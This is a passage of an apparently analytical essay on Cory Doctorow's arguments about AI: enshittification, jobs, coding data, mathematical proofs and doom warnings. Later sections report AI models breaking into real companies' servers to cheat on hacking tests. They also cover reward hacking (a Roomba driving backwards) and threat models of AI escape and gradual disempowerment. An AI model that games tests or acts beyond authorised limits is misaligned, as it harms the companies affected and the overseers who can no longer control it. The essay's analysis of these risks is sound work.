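At the end, users hate the service but struggle to leave it. According to *Digital life doesn’t have to be this way* (Larkin, 2026), Doctorow calls this state "brittle" because users might all leave at once.

Doctorow thinks technology bosses have been freed from four restraints, not that they have become greedier. One was competition, which the big companies reduced by buying other firms. Another was regulation, which weakened because American antitrust enforcers from the Reagan years onwards mostly tolerated monopolies that seemed to benefit consumers.

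The third is interoperability, which means making one product work with another, with or without its maker's permission. He told the University of Utah in an interview that 51% of web users have installed an ad blocker, but nobody has made one for an app because copyright law forbids reverse-engineering apps. The last is workers' power. Programmers were once so scarce that they could refuse to harm users, and protests by Google's staff made the company retreat from Project Maven, a military AI programme. Gizmodo reported that by late 2025, technology companies had laid off roughly 400,000 people in two years.

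Google Search is Doctorow's example of a company using AI to make an existing service worse. In his July 2025 post *When Google's slop meets webslop, search stops*, he discusses AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its search results. Websites used to let Google index them in return for visitors. A summary lets the reader stop at Google, so the website loses the visit. Google can defend this as a service to readers only if the summaries are good.

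Doctorow cites Gisele Navarro, who runs the air-purifier review site Housefresh, to argue that Google's AI summaries are unreliable. When Navarro asked Google whether particular purifiers were worth buying, it produced nearly the same favourable paragraph each time, even for a model that Wirecutter's reviewers had called the worst they ever tested and for several models that don't exist. She traced 43.1% of the statements to manufacturers' marketing and 19.5% to pages with no information about the product. Housefresh competes with Google's summaries for readers, and Navarro tested only one type of product, but neither fact easily explains why Google praised models that don't exist.

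Google's motive fits the theory less well. Enshittification is about making money at users' expense, whereas Doctorow says Google loses money on AI and uses it to persuade investors that it will keep growing. He leaves out a simpler motive, which is fear of losing users to ChatGPT. Chatbots are the most serious rival Google Search has had in twenty years, and that fear would also lead Google to put AI answers above its results. If so, competition, one of his four checks on enshittification, helped to produce the summaries he dislikes.

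Doctorow says much less about AI products getting worse, since he expects most of them to shut down. The closest he comes is his remark to Democracy Now! that AI companies will earn back their investment by making people "accept substandard products". But his theory applies easily to AI products. Investors have paid for years of cheap or free chatbots, which looks like the first stage. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for American users of the free version and the cheapest subscription, and promised that the ads would not influence the answers. Google's founders warned in 1998 that advertising would bias a search engine against its users, and began selling search ads two years later.

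Smaller signs also include the weekly limits Anthropic put on its subscribers in August 2025. But rivalry among AI companies has been pushing prices down, and many users can still switch to another chatbot fairly easily. Switching will get harder as chatbots accumulate years of each user's conversations. For now competition restrains AI companies, as Doctorow's theory predicts, but a crash that only one or two of them survived would weaken that competition.

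### "AI can't do your job"

In March 2025 Elon Musk's cost-cutting team was shrinking the US civil service while rolling out a chatbot for government work. Doctorow wrote in *AI can't do your job* that AI can't do your job, but a salesman can convince your boss to replace you with a chatbot anyway. He described Musk as the salesman and the government as the boss. By August 2026, in *Model collapse*, he was saying that AI "demonstrably" can't do your job and calling the boss "an easy mark".

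He lists several reasons why bosses fall for it in *Kickstarting "The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI"* (2026). They hand customer service to chatbots because they don't care whether anyone does it well. They enjoy replacing programmers after decades of having to be nice to them, and an AI company that fires its own programmers advertises its product. He accepts that programmers who choose their own AI tools may be right to like them. At the event Gizmodo covered, he said that AI "can write sub-routines, it can't do software architecture", because architecture means keeping a whole system in view, and letting a model take in more text at once is expensive.

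Doctorow (2026) considers the software bad. In *Why businesses lie about AI*, he borrows the consultant Nikhil Suresh's explanation for why companies still report good results, which is that executives face a coordination problem. An executive who admits that an AI project failed implicitly calls every colleague who reported success a liar or a fool. Those colleagues may get the executive fired, and the replacement will say what everyone else says. The executives would be better off if they all told the truth at once, but none of them can safely go first. In one of Suresh's stories, a division rebuilt its software for AI agents, found that ten people had used it, and then started another agent project because "every company has to do something agentic now".

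The mechanism is believable, and boards should worry about it. But Suresh's claim to have seen "0% success in a year and a half" deserves less trust. It comes from anonymous conversations and his own clients, and companies whose software works have less need of a consultant. He is also well known for an essay threatening violence to anyone who mentions AI again, and his firm now has a policy of not asking about AI projects under way, which makes it less likely to learn of any that succeed. The book also uses an MIT figure, quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, that 95% of commercial AI deployments have no measurable impact on profits, but a tool can do useful work for some time before the effect shows up in profits.

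### What the programmers' records show

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He and colleagues, uses code records, which don't depend on executives' candor, to study 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews, doubled per developer, and AI came to write about 90% of them. The share that developers later reversed didn't rise. The researchers estimate that AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied each developer's pull requests by 1.8 and reversals by 1.4.

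These results are evidence against the claim that AI demonstrably can't do the work, at least in programming. They also weaken the claim in Doctorow's August post that if every chatbot in a country stopped working tomorrow, its companies would carry on "with nary a hitch", since this company would notice within the hour.

The evidence supports his claims about human checkers much better. The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Automated review replaced some of the human review. The researchers warn that a steady acceptance rate is weak evidence of quality once review becomes lenient. In open-source projects,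 *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the accepted pull requests that people wrote with AI had received no outside review or comment.

The company had also turned its measure of output into a target. In *Model collapse*, Doctorow cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, developers told to double their pull requests can split one change into two.

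Another weakness of the slogan that AI can't do your job is that AI can put people out of work without doing anyone's whole job. If ten programmers with AI can do what thirteen did before, an employer can fire three, even though the software couldn't replace any one of the thirteen. Whether the employer does so depends on how much more software people want.

The evidence on employment is mixed and somewhat old. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, including programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar fall. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of workers to official records and found that AI had almost no effect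 on pay or hours. Neither study covers the AI agents of 2026 or found mass unemployment, which Jain says Doctorow doesn't expect.

### Miessler's objection

The security writer Daniel Miessler thinks this kind of reassurance is dangerous. In *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, Miessler (2025) says he loves the image of the reverse centaur but thinks it describes a temporary stage. He expects delivery workers, who used to drive their vans, to soon sit in mostly automated ones and eventually to be replaced by robots. He argues that companies hire people only when they have to, so most jobs will disappear permanently, and that telling workers the bubble will burst leaves them unprepared. He wants Doctorow to help work out how people should live once they no longer need to work.

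Doctorow doesn't seem to have answered Miessler directly. His closest reply is in Jacobin's *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (2026), where he calls worrying about whether AI can do your job a blind alley. He says it matters more whom the machine serves.

I don't think that reply works, because his advice depends on whether AI can do workers' jobs. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers. If AI can't do their jobs, workers can wait for the employer to find out, and if it can, they have to win protections before it is good enough to replace them. Doctorow comes close to admitting this in Jacobin's *Is There Life After AI?* (2026). He says there that experts have a lasting source of power because a company has to persuade them to work for it, and that investors love AI because it lets them substitute money for expertise. That worry is serious only to the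 extent that the substitution works.

Miessler is no more careful about timing. He doesn't say when the robots will arrive and gives no evidence that most jobs will disappear, and radiologists are still working. But the coding figures support his view more now than when he wrote.

### What Doctorow wants done

Doctorow's main remedy is collective bargaining, and his model is the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023. The writers could bargain with all the studios at once, which he calls sectoral bargaining. He told Democracy Now! that they kept this right because Hollywood's unions were powerful enough to win an exemption when Congress restricted unions in 1947. The contract they won comes close to giving writers a legal right to be centaurs, because a studio can't require a writer to use AI, but a writer may choose to with the studio's consent.

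He thinks artists who ask for more copyright are making a mistake. Media companies want a new right to control AI training, and he expects them to make artists sign it away in their standard contracts. He says Congress has repeatedly expanded copyright over forty years while creators' share of the income has fallen. He compares giving artists more copyright to giving a bullied child extra lunch money. He would rather defend the US Copyright Office's position that only human creations qualify for copyright, so that a studio has to pay people if it wants to own the copyright in what it produces.

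The argument about contracts is convincing where a few companies buy most of the work. The Copyright Office's rule protects workers less than he suggests. It allows copyright in whatever a human contributes to a partly AI-made work, so a studio could generate a script and pay one writer to revise it, and that writer might well be a reverse centaur. The rule also does little for people who write advertisements or product descriptions, because hardly anyone copies them.

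Doctorow wants interoperability for customers. He points out that American law makes it a felony for him to give readers the tools to move books he wrote from an Amazon app to a competitor's, and he calls such legal protections "outrageous". In *Model collapse*, he endorses the data scientist Lauren Leek's view that the best check on a bad recommendation feed is users' ability to leave with their data. The same right would help someone leave a chatbot that had filled up with advertisements, but it wouldn't help an Amazon delivery driver, who has no say over which apps the company uses.

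In ICWA's *Who serves whom?*, the historian Anna Gielas praises the book's diagnosis but finds its remedies "sketched rather than drawn". She thinks Doctorow missed useful models abroad, including Nordic sectoral bargaining and German works councils, elected bodies that represent a company's staff. German law gives works councils a say over any technical device that monitors employees, so a company there would have to negotiate before putting cameras like Amazon's in its vans.

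## Why he thinks warnings of AI doom help the industry

Doctorow makes three claims about AI doom, often in the same paragraph: LLMs will never become intelligent, talk about their dangers advertises them, and such talk distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a company might exaggerate a real danger, and a false alarm might distract nobody.

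### Horses and locomotives

His favourite argument against superintelligence is that expecting an LLM to become a conscious superbeing once it has enough data and computing power is like expecting to get a locomotive by breeding faster and faster horses. He used it in "Full Employment", a 2020 column for *Locus*, and again in *The real AI fight*, posted in November 2023.

Doctorow says LLMs lack a theory of the world, just as a horse lacks nearly everything that makes a locomotive work. He gave Jacobin the example of chess. Programmers used to write a software model of the board, the pieces and the rules, and then use statistics to improve the program's play. LLM developers skip the model and have computers look for correlations in all the data they can collect. Suppose A seems to cause B, but B needs both A and a second factor that accompanies A 99.9999% of the time. Correlations alone won't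 reveal the second factor until the data include enough of the one-in-a-million exceptions, so developers keep buying more data and chips. Doctorow says that an LLM playing chess sometimes puts a piece on a square where it already has one, because it has no model of the board.

"Theory-free" fairly describes what the programmers put in, but training can produce an internal model that nobody wrote. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a board. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to match a different position, the moves it predicted changed accordingly. Doctorow's history is also questionable. In *Swapping money for expertise* (2026), he says that the previous generation of AI rested on causal models and produced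 the social media algorithms, but those algorithms largely predict clicks from earlier clicks.

In *Textured*, posted on 18 September 2026, Doctorow says he doesn't mean "word-guessing program" as an insult, since it is remarkable how much sense a machine can make by guessing words. Human language turns out to be more regular than people thought. But he thinks surprises, such as Bob Dylan going electric, matter most, and that an LLM's output "can't contain any of our future surprises" because the LLM learned only from things people already know.

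### The proofs of autumn 2026

The surprises came within six weeks. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic said its model had found the core of the method without human input. Many published results assume the hypothesis is true, so a system that only repeated what it had read would have assumed it too.

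On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used Claude's help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Yates (2026) writes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The Lean community certified it within a day, and Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes*. Three years earlier, AI systems could not reliably add two numbers, Litt (2026) points out in *A beginning for mathematics*.

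These results refute the argument in *Textured*, at least for mathematics. Doctorow treats knowing some facts as if it meant knowing everything that follows from them. A system trained only on what people know can still surprise them by working out a consequence they missed. Models also learn from their own attempts at problems as well as from human writing.

Doctorow responded to AI's mathematical results in *Separable*, which he posted on 3 November, before the Riemann proof. From 1915 to 1925, Thomas Edison toured a show in which a curtain hid both live musicians and a phonograph, and audiences took the recording for a performance. Doctorow says this was because every performance they had heard until then had a performer. After hearing a few records, people noticed the hiss. He thinks many people have learned to spot chatbots in the same way, and that they now have to get used to mathematics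 without mathematicians. He calls the AI companies' achievements "flash demos" meant to keep investors' money coming, and says only mathematicians are qualified to assess the mathematical ones.

The phonograph analogy works for AI prose but not for proofs. Nobody accepted the Riemann proof because they mistook Claude for a person, and greater familiarity with AI won't expose flaws in it. Outsiders can also do some of the checking. McBurnett downloaded the formal proofs OpenAI had released and checked them for consistency on his computer, although he says he didn't understand any of them. Experts still have to confirm that each formal statement matches the claim in the announcement. Alpöge's announcement was excellent publicity, coming a day after Anthropic's shares began trading, but that doesn't make the theorem any less true.

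Some mathematicians have a complaint closer to Doctorow's. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof has to give people understanding. Goedecke (2026), in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, reports that even before the Riemann result, almost 5,000 mathematicians had signed a declaration that solving problems is only a proxy for insight. But they are worried because AI solves the problems, which gives little reason to think it can't do much.

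Doctorow told Jacobin that people call a technology AI while it does something they believe only a conscious mind can do, and drop the label once they realise it has no mind. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who warns about AI risk, sees this kind of retreat as moving the goalposts. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* (2026), he recalls a fellow researcher telling him, within a week of the proof, that AI isn't creative because it has never come up with a *question* as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Doctorow and Häggström could both be right, but if machines keep doing things that were supposed to require a mind, their lack of one becomes less and less reassuring.

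### Danger without a mind

Much of Doctorow's case is about consciousness and intention. In *The Claude Delusion* (2026), he compares an LLM's output to a sunset as an atheist sees it, which may be beautiful even though nobody chose the colours. He says people who chat with an LLM hallucinate a person at the other end. But he doesn't rule out machine minds in principle. In 2023 he wrote that, as a materialist, he was prepared to believe people might build something that replicates whatever makes him himself.

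He may well be right that LLMs aren't conscious, but the argument for existential risk only requires a system that can do enormous damage and that behaves in ways its makers didn't want and can't stop. Such a system wouldn't have to be conscious, just as a virus can kill millions of people without intending anything.

In *Ayyyyyy Eyeeeee* (2023), Doctorow gave a harmless example of what engineers call reward hacking. Someone programmed a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to minimise collisions, which it detected with a sensor on its front. The Roomba learned to drive backwards, battering itself against the furniture without the sensor registering the impacts. Many people who fear superintelligence worry about a much more capable system with a similar fault. Doctorow also worried as a child about mindless machines ending the world. He told Salon that in the 1980s he was afraid a flock of seagulls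 would set off an automated missile launch. He concluded that the problem is the nuclear weapons, whether or not AI controls them.

The proofs don't show that a dangerous superintelligence is coming. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because computers can easily check the answers, which isn't true of running a company or winning a war. Still, Doctorow needs an argument about what LLMs will be unable to *do*, and saying that they lack intentions or work by guessing words doesn't provide one.

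### The drone that killed nobody

Doctorow's second claim relies on "criti-hype", the technology critic Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that accepts a company's claims about its product's power but calls that power frightening. Doctorow's usual example is Facebook. Critics said it had learned to control people by hacking their dopamine, which was what Facebook wanted advertisers to believe when it charged them a premium.

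In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference that a drone in a simulation had killed its operator because the operator sometimes ordered it not to kill a target. Newspapers around the world repeated the story, but no such simulation had taken place. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the talk, later explained that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment.

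Doctorow asked why an officer would invent a story that seemed to be an argument for closing his own department. He answered that a drone clever enough to identify its operator as an obstacle is a powerful weapon as well as a dangerous one, and that generals would want to buy it if engineers could fix that one fault. This explains well why the story might appeal to a weapons buyer, but it is only a guess about Hamilton's motive, and he might have been making a case for more testing.

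In *Three more AI psychoses* (March 2026), Doctorow extended the point to people who consider AI uniquely evil. He argued that they help the companies by agreeing that AI is exceptional, because the bubble depends on that belief. He considers AI a normal technology with an exceptional bubble around it.

### The break-ins of 2026

Unlike Hamilton's drone, the AI hacking incidents of 2026 really happened. In one, OpenAI's models entered the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a hacking test. Doctorow discussed the incident that September in *LLMs are real, AI is fake* and warned that anyone who repeats stories about how dangerous AI is helps its makers raise capital.

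He says there that a simple program repeatedly prompted the chatbot for the next step, carried out its suggestion and reported the result, so the chatbot wasn't really directing the operation. The chatbot had learned from published records of hacking contests, in which people look for ways around the rules and brag about it. According to Doctorow, it imitated both the tricks and the bragging, so the menacing messages that journalists quoted weren't a sign that it was becoming conscious.

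Doctorow's explanation is a useful answer to anyone who thinks the chatbot had developed a personality, but it doesn't make the incident less serious. If the program only passed messages back and forth, then the chatbot chose the steps, so for Hugging Face's purposes it directed the operation. Doctorow also says that a system like this will most likely make a bad guess and get stuck, but this one got into a real company's servers.

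Anthropic reviewed four break-ins by its own models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly, because they discounted evidence that their targets were real. It found no attempt by the models to hide anything. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

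Doctorow could accept most of Anthropic's account, which describes careless testing and software that kept going when it should have stopped. That account still supports a central worry of people who study AI risk, that a capable system will pursue its task in ways nobody authorised. The incidents have also been bad advertising. Bloomberg reported in early December that the European Commission was planning formal investigations of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic raised a record sum two months after its review, so the break-ins evidently didn't deter investors, but that doesn't show they attracted any.

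### Believers and cynics

The computer scientist Cal Newport agrees with Doctorow about how the hacking tools work but rejects his theory about marketing. Based on years of their words and actions, Newport thinks AI executives sincerely believe they are about to create a godlike machine and are terrified of it. Doctorow replied in *On the sincerity of AI bosses*, posted on 17 September. He accepts that some executives are sincere, but thinks they sit in boardrooms with cynics who find the scare stories useful for selling software and shares, and that each group believes it is using the other.

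He thinks the alliance starts to break down when its members' interests diverge. AI companies that buy huge numbers of Nvidia's chips began calling for limits that would hurt chip sales, and Nvidia's chief executive then described the chips as equipment for ordinary cloud software. Doctorow also suggests that the AI companies want the government to interrupt a race that is ruining them. That is plausible, but it differs from his theory about advertising, because a pause would save the companies money by halting the growth that investors are paying for.

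The mixture is probably realistic, but it makes this theory as hard to test as his account of AI's investors. Having a motive to give a warning also doesn't make the warning false.

Many of the people who warn about AI have no AI product to sell. Häggström is an academic, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky were discussing these ideas at Stanford in 2006, when there was no chatbot industry to promote. A reviewer from the AI safety movement who admired much of Doctorow's 2026 book objected to this part of it. The reviewer accepted that AI companies oversell unreliable products, but pointed out that one can't infer from this how capable later products will be. To dismiss the risk, Doctorow would have to show which step in the argument for it fails.

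### Does doom distract?

Doctorow's third claim was prominent in *The real AI fight*, which he wrote just after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. Journalists described this as a battle between effective altruists and effective accelerationists. According to Doctorow, the altruists want safety measures to keep superintelligence from destroying humanity, while the accelerationists also expect superintelligence but want to build it faster. He saw little difference between the two sides. Following the technology writer Molly White, he contrasted both with people who study present harms, such as biased algorithms and the hidden, badly paid labour behind AI. His example was the system that the insurer Cigna used to deny medical claims. White thought it "incredibly convenient" for the companies that everyone was discussing a hypothetical superintelligence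 instead of present harms.

Some scholars side with Doctorow. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, traces today's arguments about AI to the science fiction of the 1990s and calls it a scandal that this fiction still shapes debate. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of doom distract people from AI's immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about those harms. This is good evidence about ordinary readers, but legislators have limited time and might still neglect one problem while holding hearings on the other.

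### Pascal's wager in Montreal

In April 2026 Doctorow debated these questions in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for the research behind modern AI and now warns about its dangers. Bengio runs LawZero, which aims to build safe, open and auditable AI as an international public good. He told the audience that AI would soon be superhuman and that doing nothing about even the possibility of disaster would be wildly irresponsible.

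Doctorow answered afterwards in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*. Pascal argued that a rational person should live as though God exists, because the possible reward is infinite and the sacrifice is small. Doctorow thought Bengio was making the same argument about AI, and asked, "how do you know when you've lost?" The industry had already spent a fortune without producing a god. Altman wanted another $2 trillion to $3 trillion, and Elon Musk was talking about enclosing the sun to capture all its energy. Doctorow wrote that if one sun wasn't enough, the believers would want two, or two thousand.

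The comparison with Pascal is weaker than it looks. Pascal's argument is suspicious because an infinite reward outweighs any sacrifice, however improbable the reward is, but the AI argument doesn't need infinite stakes. If there is a 10% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 800 million, and a precaution that removed just a hundredth of that risk would save 8 million lives in expectation. If the chance were one in a trillion, the expected number of deaths would be 0.008, and hardly anyone would take precautions. The argument therefore depends on the probability. Doctorow mocks the 10% figure, and nobody can calculate it reliably, but to justify a tiny figure instead he needs his first claim, that LLMs can't become dangerous enough.

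Doctorow's question about when to stop spending is a good one to ask Altman and Musk. It is a weaker challenge to people who want AI companies to slow down, since they would gladly stop. Bengio is a partial exception because LawZero would build AI too. People who urge caution should also be able to say what would change their minds, and several years without progress in AI's abilities would be a reasonable answer.

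### The artificial life-forms already here

Doctorow said he shared Bengio's fear of artificial life-forms that escape human control, corrupt public knowledge and take over governments. He thinks these life-forms already exist and are called limited liability corporations. He returned to the idea on 4 December in *Regulating, fast and slow*, which contrasts a "robot apocalypse" with a "corporate apocalypse". In the corporate apocalypse, people live under constant surveillance and companies have become ungovernable.

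This fits poorly with his argument about minds. A corporation isn't conscious, at least not as a single being, yet Doctorow considers it an urgent danger to the human race. So he can't dismiss the danger from AI on the ground that AI isn't conscious.

Corporations also depend on people, who can refuse to do things. Doctorow counts workers' power among the forces that used to restrain technology companies, and a company that could run on AI would be free of that restraint. So the corporate danger he describes would get worse if he turned out to be wrong about what LLMs can do. The reviewer from the AI safety movement wanted to bring Doctorow's ideas into that field, where some researchers study "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose control bit by bit because institutions keep finding it profitable to rely on machines, without any moment when an AI seizes power. The reviewer thought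 that reverse centaurs could be an early stage of that process.

Doctorow ended his post about Montreal by offering Bengio a deal. They would first build the public goods that both of them want, which for Doctorow means open, auditable software to replace the American platforms that other countries depend on. If they defeated the corporations and the "evil god" was still a threat, he would help Bengio fight it. This order suits Doctorow better than Bengio, who thinks superhuman AI is close and so can't easily wait for corporate power to end.

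Doctorow and people who fear superintelligence might find it easier to agree on slowing the largest AI projects. Doctorow told Salon that he saw no need for a moratorium on AI, but he wants someone to puncture the bubble as soon as possible because a later crash would do more damage. If investors stopped paying for ever larger models, people who fear superintelligence would get some of the delay they have asked for.
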